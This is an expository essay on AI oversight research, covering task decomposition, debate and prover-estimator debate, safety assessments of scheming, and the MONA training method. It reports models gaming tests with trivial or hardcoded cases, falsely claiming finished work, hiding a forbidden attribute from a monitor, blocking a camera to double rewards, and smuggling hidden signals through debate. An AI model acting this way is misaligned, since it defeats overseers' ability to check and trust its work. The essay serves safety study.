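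Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by making the steps larger. When the votes on a move disagree, their method asks the model to work out the next eight moves, which may reveal that its first choice leads to a contradiction. The method then combines votes from overlapping sequences. This let o4-mini solve the puzzle with up to 13 pieces on each side, or 195 moves. But if the first votes all agree on a wrong move, the method accepts it without looking ahead. Different models had trouble with different moves, so the researchers suggest that combining several models might also help.

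A larger step is therefore sometimes easier to judge than a smaller one. Ought's judges went wrong when the evidence they needed was elsewhere in the film review, and o4-mini did better on its hardest moves when it could see where they led. Eight moves were enough in the puzzle, but a reader might need the rest of a detective story to judge one of its clues.

### What must pass between steps

In the Towers of Hanoi, the current arrangement of discs and the previous move contain everything the next step needs, so the model doesn't need a record of the half-million moves that came before. A short summary of half a novel, by contrast, always leaves out something the next step could need.

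Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, call the information lost between steps a *handoff tax*. They weigh it against the errors a model makes as the history it reads grows longer. Dividing a task is worthwhile when starting each step with a fresh history prevents more errors than the handoffs cause. On this account, the Tower of Hanoi is an ideal case because its million handoffs lose almost no information, whereas a book summary can lose something essential in any of its four rounds.

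They tested the idea by having a model reconcile a ledger, one transaction after another. After measuring both effects separately, they predicted that a series of agents, each handling five transactions, would start to do better than a single agent at about ten transactions. The divided system won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. This is encouraging for routine work, but it comes from one task and one model. They also didn't test ledgers short enough for the single agent to win.

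The skill of whoever divides the task also matters. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment in which a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a lot of context, while automated ways of organising several agents failed. Someone who understands the whole task can decide what information each part needs. This is much harder for a plan that no human understands, because whoever writes the handoffs has to know which details will matter later.

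### People judged the plan, and models checked the steps

Nobody approved the million moves in MAKER, which would have taken a person about 2,900 hours at ten seconds per move, or more than a year of full-time work. Instead, the system chose each move by a vote among repeated answers from the same model. The votes could only establish which move the model most often gave when asked to follow the strategy. People had judged the strategy beforehand and knew that it worked.

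In the puzzle, people understood the plan and left the steps to machines. Decomposition was supposed to do the reverse for Marta, who would judge the steps because she could not understand the plan. The book summariser is closer to her situation because people judged its small tasks, but they also understood the overall procedure and knew what a good summary was. Both systems are evidence that models can carry out a procedure people already have, but neither tested a strategy people could not have found.

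Even when every step is correct, the result depends on the plan. MAKER's strategy takes the stack to the third peg only if the number of discs is even. With 21 discs, the same rule takes it to the second. Each of the 2,097,151 moves would be legal and follow the instructions, so voting would confirm them all, and the stack would end up on the wrong peg. An overseer could foresee this only if she knew how the number of discs affects the destination, and she would not learn that from checking moves one at a time.

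Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at having models divide the work themselves, in a small experiment on multiplication. gpt-4.1-mini proposed several ways to split each problem, voted on them, solved the parts and voted again on how to combine the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model did more than follow a given strategy, but people have known how to break multiplication into steps for centuries and can easily check the answer. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into steps small enough for a model, or whether finding the right division would take too much computation.

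They also expect small steps to make AI safer. If each request has a narrow purpose and contains little information, people can inspect it and limit its effects more easily, and it is harder for several agents to cooperate on something harmful. The work can also go to small models, which may be less dangerous than the most capable ones. These are sensible precautions against a model that pursues its own aims, but they offer little protection against a harmful strategy. A model that receives only an arrangement and a rule can infer almost nothing about what the rule is for, much like the workers in Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy.

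A system like MAKER could issue Marta's 14,600 quotas without a mistake, but it would keep the skippers ignorant as reliably as it rotated the boats.

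## Debates and safety assessments with sound parts and a wrong whole

MAKER's designers knew a winning strategy before the first move. An overseer without such knowledge could ask a second AI to look for weak steps in the first one's plan. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, an oversight method based on this idea. One AI divides its case into subclaims, and its opponent picks the one that seems false. The first AI divides that subclaim further, and they continue until a human judge can decide whether the remaining subclaim is true.

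*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could work for a large software change. The reviewing AI claims that a function gives a wrong result. The coding AI traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the software uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. But the reviewer must already have some idea where the mistake is.

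### Arguments that nobody can fault

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that debaters often lack this knowledge. They had asked people to debate physics questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help.

Barnes and Christiano had already found rules against several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater's claims were each correct but misleading together, the opponent could make the debate about what they implied. They had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, where both sides know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is too long to search and neither knows which step contains the mistake.

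Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one of them is wrong. The honest debater can't tell which, and can truthfully say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. Now suppose the conclusion is true and all 100 steps hold. A dishonest opponent can still claim that one step is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being it. The judge hears the same dispute in both cases. Checking 50 steps would give her only an even chance of finding the flaw, if there is one, and debate is meant to spare her from checking that many.

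A person can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano give an example from arithmetic. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some value *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one is false could also find the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest proof.

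They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim *F*. The debater picks a proposition *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first assertion is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so exactly one of them is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, only one of which is false, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

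As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell from practice, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They reported no success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments.

Honest debaters have a related difficulty. An expert may trust a conclusion because of concepts and experience the judge lacks, so the expert has to replace a short argument with a long one whose steps a layperson can follow. Some honest arguments about physics had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If an argument has 100 steps with independent errors, the judge must be 99.9% sure of each step to be 90% sure of the conclusion.

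They concluded that debate can justify trust in an argument only if the argument is small enough to search or would still hold despite many mistakes, and that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. Iterated amplification has the same problem. A person may divide a question into subquestions that the AI can't answer, and the resulting tree of questions can look like a good one unless someone expands all of it.

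The underlying difficulty is that correct judgements of the steps may leave the whole almost completely open. If every step has a 99% chance of being right, the argument's chances depend on how the possible mistakes are related:

| Relation between the possible mistakes | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Exactly one step is wrong, but nobody knows which | 0% |
| The mistakes are independent | 37% |
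| All the steps rest on one assumption and fail together | 99% |

A judge who has assessed each step perfectly still can't tell which row she is in.

### Putting a probability on every step

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed in response, does not require the honest side to find the flaw. It gives the two AIs different roles:

1. The *prover* answers the question and divides the supporting claim into subclaims.
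2. The *estimator* states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. It can say, for instance, that each of them is probably true but that they are not all true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim for further debate and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in turn. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

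The prover gains points when the estimator's later probabilities, or finally the judge's verdict, differ from an earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points when they differ in the other direction. Later rounds count for more, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses once it is shown to be right.

Consider the scoring of a single challenge in the example with one hidden flaw. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being right, and the prover objects that this is too low for one of them. If the step is sound, the prover gains 0.01. If it is the flawed step, the prover loses 0.99. Since the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can expect

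0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Hiding a mistake from everyone, including itself, therefore earns the prover nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result depends on a property they call *stability*. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors may be related in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that these errors change its conclusion is at most ρ × ε. For an argument that needs all of its 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the whole argument certain to be wrong.

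Arguments from a body of evidence can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. So ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

If the prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, it can secure an expected score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by answering honestly, where *d* is the number of rounds, whatever the estimator does. If it answers some questions wrongly, a suitable estimator can limit its average score roughly in proportion. A prover that is right 80% of the time would get at most 80% of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small margin of error. Training that rewards the prover by its score should therefore favour correct answers. These results come from a July 2026 revision, made because the original proof relied on a mistaken definition of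 stability.

The estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the prover, as long as each round has only a few subclaims. The bound on its work contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The estimator must also know roughly what the prover knows. Irving acknowledged in an online discussion that a stronger or very different prover might construct arguments that the estimator could not defend against. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a correct result in every debate, since it concerns average scores over many questions.

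Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. Without it, a dishonest prover still can't expect to gain, but an honest one may lose. An AI whose correct and valuable plan depends on 100 delicate steps would have no good way to defend it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish such a plan from a flawed one.

In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that the technical work impressed her but did not solve her original examples. She had always seen the difficulty as recognising good arguments, since anyone can avoid bad ones by rejecting everything that looks obfuscated. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments could plausibly have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

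### How much searching a fragile argument needs

A result from October 2026 suggests that this limit is more than a weakness of one protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of debate in which the opponent may object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if it is, the AI that made the argument loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

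Suppose an AI defends a conclusion that holds only if most papers in a field support it, and claims that two thirds do. If most do not, at least a quarter of the papers the AI counts as support are miscounted. Checking one of these papers at random would expose the false claim with a probability of at least 1/4, so ten such checks would expose it at least 94% of the time. If the AI claims instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, a single miscounted paper could change the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50.

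In general, a debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. Dividing a fragile argument more finely doesn't help. If an argument has 128 steps that must all hold, the opponent can pick one step directly or choose between two halves seven times. Either way, the probability of reaching a single flaw is 1/128, because 2⁷ = 128.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgements as answers from a closed box can need substantially fewer of them. An improvement would have to use knowledge about how the judge reaches her answers or how they are connected. Their protocol has advantages over prover-estimator debate, since its guarantee holds for each individual question and an honest debater doesn't have to adapt its strategy to its opponent's. It still assumes that the human judge is right about the question that finally reaches her.

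These results are all theorems about idealised debaters. *When Debate Fails* (2026) reports what Guan and Hou describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, with about a billion parameters, to debate questions about long passages of text, and used larger models in place of the human judge. The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Instead, the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour.

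Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain this, and that ordinary training may not reach the honest outcome even where one exists in theory. Their evidence is stronger as a warning about training than as a judgment of the protocol. The models were very small, and the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before any training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on the larger models' answers to the subclaims, but the protocol is meant for questions where such answers are unavailable.

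A debate that reaches the right verdict can still influence the judge in other ways, because many different true arguments may support the same answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that chooses among these arguments for a purpose of its own. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a series of probabilities, and the rules tolerate a small error in each. By shifting every report slightly, the debater can convey information unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, with little risk of losing the debate.

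Each shift is too small to matter alone, like the settings on Quinn's dial. Holland and colleagues therefore propose checking several consecutive reports together for a persistent bias, which limits this tactic but not all others. An AI could also choose between Marta's two truthful explanations of the fishing schedule, and a judge who checked only for accuracy would accept either.

### Ten favourable papers

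Developers may eventually need to combine many judgements like these to decide whether an AI is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how they might do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lists a debate protocol without obfuscated arguments among the requirements. Even if debate worked perfectly on each piece of evidence, someone would still have to combine the evidence.

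Bowkis and colleagues consider this problem for a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. The research ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents are not scheming themselves, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

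In an *output-level failure*, a single piece of research contains a mistake that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be more common in AI research than in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For instance, an agent might include "scheming" in a test file's name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

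Most of this is argument, but Bowkis and colleagues cite measurements of misleading work from developers' own reports. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can misrepresent their work, but they don't measure how often a careful reviewer would be fooled.

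In an *aggregation-level failure*, each piece of research is correct, including its stated uncertainty, and the mistake comes from how the pieces are combined. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how AI systems work. Their example includes no figures, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each of the ten papers reports a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, so each pass halves the odds of scheming. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the odds from 1:1 to 1:1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%.

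Now suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, even a scheming model passes every test. A scheming model then passes all ten with a probability of

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

while a harmless one passes them with certainty. Since the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, the probability of scheming is now 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. More papers of the same kind barely reduce it:

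| Number of favourable papers | If independent | If they share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false | If they share an assumption with a 1% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 34% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9% | 1.0% |

One study that cut doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would be more useful than any number of further papers that relied on it.

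A reviewer who allows for this doubt in each paper can still go wrong when she combines them. Suppose she correctly concludes that a scheming model would pass any one of the tests 55% of the time. If she then treats the ten papers as independent, she gets odds of 0.55¹⁰ to 1 that the model is scheming, or a probability of about 0.25%. Her ten judgements are right, but this probability is too low by a factor of about 36, because she has counted the possible failure of one shared assumption as ten independent failures. MAKER's voting formula would go wrong in the same way if the model's errors had a common cause.

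Bowkis and colleagues see several sources of such connections. Copies of one model share their training and its faults, human reviewers share biases, and researchers in a field share methods and concepts. Comparing papers two at a time may miss some connections. For example, when two coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in any pair, but any two of them determine the third. The connections can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that had ruled this out fail together.

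### Whether a protocol can recombine the judgements

According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight protocols don't handle the connections between the parts of an assessment well. Debate usually divides a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, and it is clear how the verdicts on those steps combine. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that are related in complicated ways, and there is no agreed rule for combining them.

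Prover-estimator debate, which Irving also worked on, partly answers this criticism. Its estimator must specify how the subclaims are related, and the definition of stability allows for errors that occur together. But stability gives only a worst-case bound. If a conclusion follows a two-thirds majority of studies and each study has a 10% chance of being wrong, stability guarantees only that the conclusion has at most a 40% chance of being wrong. This guards against false confidence but doesn't help a developer show that the risk is low. The protocol also treats the judge's final answers as correct, so if she shares the assumption behind all ten papers, she will approve whichever one the debate brings to her.

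More precise guarantees need independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough of it, but they leave open whether people can recognise when evidence is independent. Someone who sees three pieces of evidence may not be able to tell whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by basing the assessment on a few key papers, which would have fewer connections to consider. But if an AI chose those papers, the assessment would depend on the AI's judgement of which ones matter.

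Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition still helps where the subtasks are easier to judge than the whole. They call it an open question whether the subtasks of safety research are easier to judge. One of the harder ones is deciding how much an experiment on a specially trained model reveals about the next model.

They suggest several ways to investigate it but report no results yet. Researchers could choose problems that experts can judge and laypeople can't, and see whether a protocol brings the laypeople closer to the experts' answers. They could test how well AI agents predict sets of connected events, which would directly measure the skill of combining evidence. They could also have one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with its own AI, tries to find them.

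Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely. The agent would score well if another agent could predict the original conclusions from these studies alone. In the example of the ten papers, a study that let an agent predict all ten results perfectly would still contain their shared assumption, and the probability of scheming would still be about 9%. But a person reading one study instead of ten might be more likely to notice the assumption and ask for it to be tested.

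## MONA, which trains an AI only on steps its overseer approves

Debate helps a judge find the fault in an AI's argument, but an AI might still learn plans whose faults no judge could find, however much help she had. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is meant to stop an AI from learning certain harmful plans even if its overseer can't tell that the plans are harmful.

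"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares the strategies that human experts understand to an area lit by a spotlight. Most oversight research tries to widen the light until it covers whatever the AI does, while MONA gives the AI no reason to leave the lit area.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where the undeserved reward depends on several steps together. Single-step hacking needs only one undesired action, such as telling a user what he wants to hear. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks harder to detect, because early steps can corrupt how people evaluate later ones, and a long series of steps can lead to situations no human has experienced.

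### Foresight from the overseer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action depends on everything that follows from it. At step *i*, training favours the action that maximises the expected value of

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for step *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a strange first move leads to a high reward fifty moves later, the AI can learn to make that move even if no one understands why it works.

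MONA drops every term after the first and puts the overseer's forecast in their place. Training then favours the action that maximises

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is her approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that she can base this estimate on the AI's own explanation, on a forecasting exercise or on thousands of hours of research, but never on what actually happens after the action. The AI can still learn long plans if each step looks useful to her in advance. Christiano's approval-directed agents were an earlier version of this idea.

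MONA is stricter than most of what developers now call process supervision. David Lindner, one of the researchers, discussed the difference with AXRP host Daniel Filan in June 2025. Developers who reward individual reasoning steps usually still train the AI to maximise the sum of those rewards, so it can learn to accept a lower reward on one step for a higher one later, which MONA prevents.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper formalizes this using a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it influences. An AI has a *control incentive* over an event if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that event, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state of the environment and every later reward. With MONA, they run only through the state that the action immediately produces, the reward for that step and the overseer's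 approval. The AI therefore gains nothing in training by setting up a later reward.

The theorem concerns incentives, so it doesn't rule out multi-step hacks with another cause, such as a disposition the AI acquired in earlier training. The AI also still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so it may learn to make a step look better than it is.

### Ten copies of the same test

In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, then the program to be tested. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests for correctness but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. This setup imitates a future in which people need an AI's help to measure that AI's performance.

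The researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA ten times each, using the same ratings for both. They told the model, Gemini, to act as a bad programmer because it was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, the test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned whatever list it received. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward overall, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had kept hidden.

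An invented example shows why the two methods diverge. It follows the experiment in giving the tests a tenth of the program's weight:

| | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Trivial tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is higher. When MONA trains the model to write tests, it compares only 0.10 with 0.08.

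This result depends on the rater marking down trivial tests. Filan pointed out that a rater who cared only about correctness would give both sets 0.10, so MONA would favor neither. Lindner agreed that the result probably depended on the rater, which seems to have rewarded thoroughness slightly without being asked to. He considered this realistic, because a person who can't judge tests well would still find ten identical ones odd. But the team had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well MONA works when the overseer notices nothing odd.

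Some models also cheated within the second step by writing a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. MONA does not prevent this. The researchers discouraged it by penalizing long programs, which they could do because they knew about the trick.

### Loan decisions and a hidden signal

The second experiment tested whether a model would learn to get information past a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash read an invented loan application, wrote a summary of it, and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The model was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it in the summary. But the researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer 100% of the time, and cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) only 70%.

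A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The best average score without using nationality was therefore

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Over five runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced models that scored well above 0.4, while the monitor penalised almost nothing. The models had learned to convey nationality through small differences in how they described applicants. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the models' performance fell sharply, which confirmed that they were using nationality. The models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect them.

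Here too both methods received the same feedback on each step, so that feedback alone was not enough to prevent the hack. MONA prevented it because the reward for the decision no longer affected how the model learned to write summaries. The monitor had little influence. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model trained in the ordinary way still concealed nationality.

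The model made better decisions than one might expect, given that MONA never rewarded it for including useful information in its summaries. Lindner thinks this is because the applications were short and the summaries could be any length, so the model could repeat everything that seemed relevant. He expects performance to suffer on longer documents unless the overseer also rates how informative the summary is.

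### A box in front of the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. An agent pushes boxes around and is supposed to get one of them into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. Each box in the hole earns 1 and each move costs 0.01, so an agent that delivers one box in *m* moves earns

1 − 0.01*m*.

If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, the game continues after the first delivery and the agent can score twice. With *e* extra moves, it earns

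2 − 0.01(*m* + *e*).

This is more than the honest result whenever *e* is below 100. The game always stops after 50 moves, so blocking the camera earns more whenever the agent has time to finish. For example, an agent would earn 0.92 by delivering one box honestly in 8 moves, and 1.72 by blocking the camera and delivering both in 28.

An agent trained on one move at a time gets no credit for the second box when it blocks the camera. Every move carries a penalty of 0.01, so whether blocking the camera is worthwhile depends on the approval it gets. The researchers simulated the overseer with a well-behaved agent that delivers one box and stops. The approval for each move was the reward this agent could expect if it took over from there. Blocking the camera doesn't help it deliver its single box, so the move got no extra approval, and the agent trained with MONA didn't learn to make it. The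 simulated overseer didn't need to know that an agent could block the camera. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA removed the habit.

The researchers varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of moves whose rewards count in training, from 1 to 50 to find out how far ahead an agent can safely look. Beyond a certain horizon, agents began to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, which narrowed the range of horizons at which they completed it without blocking the camera. Lindner was surprised by how little the errors mattered, but acknowledged that random errors are a mild test. An overseer consistently biased towards moves that happen to prepare a hack would be more dangerous.

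### How much to judge at once

Someone has to decide how much work counts as one step, because real tasks aren't divided into steps in advance. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than what the AI would need to do unacceptable harm in a single step. Lindner suggested letting a research agent work for an hour and asking whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring its results. For a very capable AI the safe limit might be much shorter, and the paper gives no way to calculate it.

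Steps can also be too small. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, one of its authors advised against judging a computer-using AI click by click, and suggested steps of perhaps 100 such actions. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each step and everything the AI had done before it. She would then be better placed than the amnesiac self-torturer, who couldn't remember how he had reached his present setting.

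A longer horizon usually makes an AI more capable and increases the risk of multi-step hacks, but there are exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to choose between two paths. Lindner recalled rewards like these, which give the totals stated in the paper:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

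An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, which is much worse. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path again.

Because of exceptions like this, the researchers could not prove that a short horizon rules out hacks of a given length. An agent might take the first step of a long hack because that step happens to be rewarding in itself, which would bring the rest within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues think that agents will rarely stumble on a serious hack this way, and that doing so is much less dangerous than searching for one.

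### When approval depends on outcomes

Checking what a step leads to could make approval more accurate. The loan experiment tested a cautious version of this. After the model wrote a summary, a separate model that was not being trained made the decision, and its score served as the approval for the summary.

The hack returned because approval again measured the final outcome, which was better when the summaries contained the forbidden information. Training no longer rewarded the model for helping its own later self, but the model could earn approval by influencing the separate model. Its summaries again conveyed nationality, and the separate model's decisions came to depend on nationality even though no one had trained that model to look for it.

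Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of constructing approval, from the safest to the one that leaves the AI most free:

| What the overseer bases her approval on | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Her forecast of how well she could finish the task herself after this step | Excludes plans that she couldn't carry out |
| Her forecast of how useful the step is if the AI continues, without seeing what it does next | Excludes strategies whose purpose she can't see |
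| The forecast of a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that a hack produces it |
| The reward she gets when she finishes the task herself, in a simulation or in reality | The step may nudge her into completing a hack without realising it |
| The reward the AI gets when it finishes the task in a simulation | Excludes only hacks that rely on something missing from the simulation |
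| The reward the AI gets when it finishes the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the best choice in many cases and believe their main experiments used it. They left testing the order as a whole to later work.

The methods also differ in how close the overseer's approval comes to an intention in Bratman's sense. An overseer who uses the first method has her own plan in which the step has a purpose, so her approval comes close, whereas with the last method she merely accepts whatever produced a good score. But even the first method doesn't guarantee that she intends the AI's whole plan, because each approval rests on the continuation she imagines at that moment. Marta might approve keeping one boat in port on Monday because she pictures the rest of the fleet fishing as usual, and approve a different boat's quota on Tuesday for a reason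 that assumes something else. MONA has no mechanism to make these imagined plans agree with each other or with what the AI eventually does.

### What the method gives up

The researchers acknowledge that an AI trained this way won't learn strategies its overseer can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. They doubt, for example, that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's Move 37. They propose the method for AI that is far more capable than humans and don't recommend it for present systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly detect and correct.

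Detection may become less reliable when developers penalise an AI in training for being caught. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that earns money through a computer and discovers that it can send people malicious software and demand a ransom. A simple scanner would catch this. But if ordinary training penalises the AI whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the AI may learn to disguise the software instead of giving up the scheme. They compare this to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. With MONA, the AI could learn to disguise the software only if doing so looked useful to the overseer.

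Under MONA, Marta would rate a simpler arrangement more highly because she can't see why it helps to give each boat a different quota every day. The AI would never learn the schedule that depends on keeping her skippers ignorant, but she also wouldn't get the steady catch. She might get both safety and the catch if the AI could explain the relation between boats and fish well enough for her to see why the varying quotas help, but her judgment would then depend again on how the AI presented the case.

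Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote about this idea before it was called MONA, thinks the loss of performance may be too large for the method to be practical. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he expects the loss to be very large for AI capable enough to be dangerous, and "potentially infinite" in the sense that the AI couldn't do anything of significance. He thinks this because he expects such AI to learn much as a human brain does, by reinforcement learning with an internal model of the world. He warns that this assessment may not apply to systems built on language models.

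Byrnes accepts that the method solves one real problem. An AI might occasionally gain a little money or influence in a way its developers don't notice, do better at its task as a result, and so learn to make such gains more often and more skilfully. If training never rewards the consequences of real actions, this cycle can't start.

He is less confident about what happens within a step. In the version he considers, an AI might think for five hours in a way no human can follow and then propose a single email. The overseer judges only the email, so training still favours whatever private thinking produces proposals she likes. That would include planning, inventing new strategies and predicting her reactions. He expects the AI's explanations of its proposals to grow more elaborate and become subtly manipulative, or even false where she can't check the facts. He considers this much less dangerous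 than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape. But if the AI did develop long-term aims of its own, it could use the same abilities to pursue them, and a single proposal could begin an irreversible plan.

The main reply to worries that MONA would make AI less capable is that people can recognise work better than any they could produce. Lindner said that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he would never have thought of it. An AI trained on such judgements could become a better researcher than he is, and better still if the judges were stronger researchers. He thinks MONA could produce significantly superhuman systems, good enough to bring many of the benefits, such as automating research on AI safety, though he doesn't claim that it could match the best results of ordinary training.

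A theorem in the paper supports a modest version of this. Suppose approval equals the reward a human expert could expect to earn if she took over after the AI's step. Then an AI that maximises MONA's objective perfectly earns at least as much measured reward as the expert, because at every step it picks the best available action instead of the one she would have chosen. The theorem doesn't show how much better the AI does, and it assumes the expert forecasts her own performance correctly.

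The experiments can't show how much performance MONA gives up. In all three, it did better than ordinary training at what the researchers wanted, but they had designed each experiment so that the measured reward was wrong. On a task with an accurate reward, MONA might do worse. Filan suggested measuring the difference by training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur, to see how far it could surpass that player. Lindner thought this was a great idea.

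### An overseer who foresees the reward but not the fault

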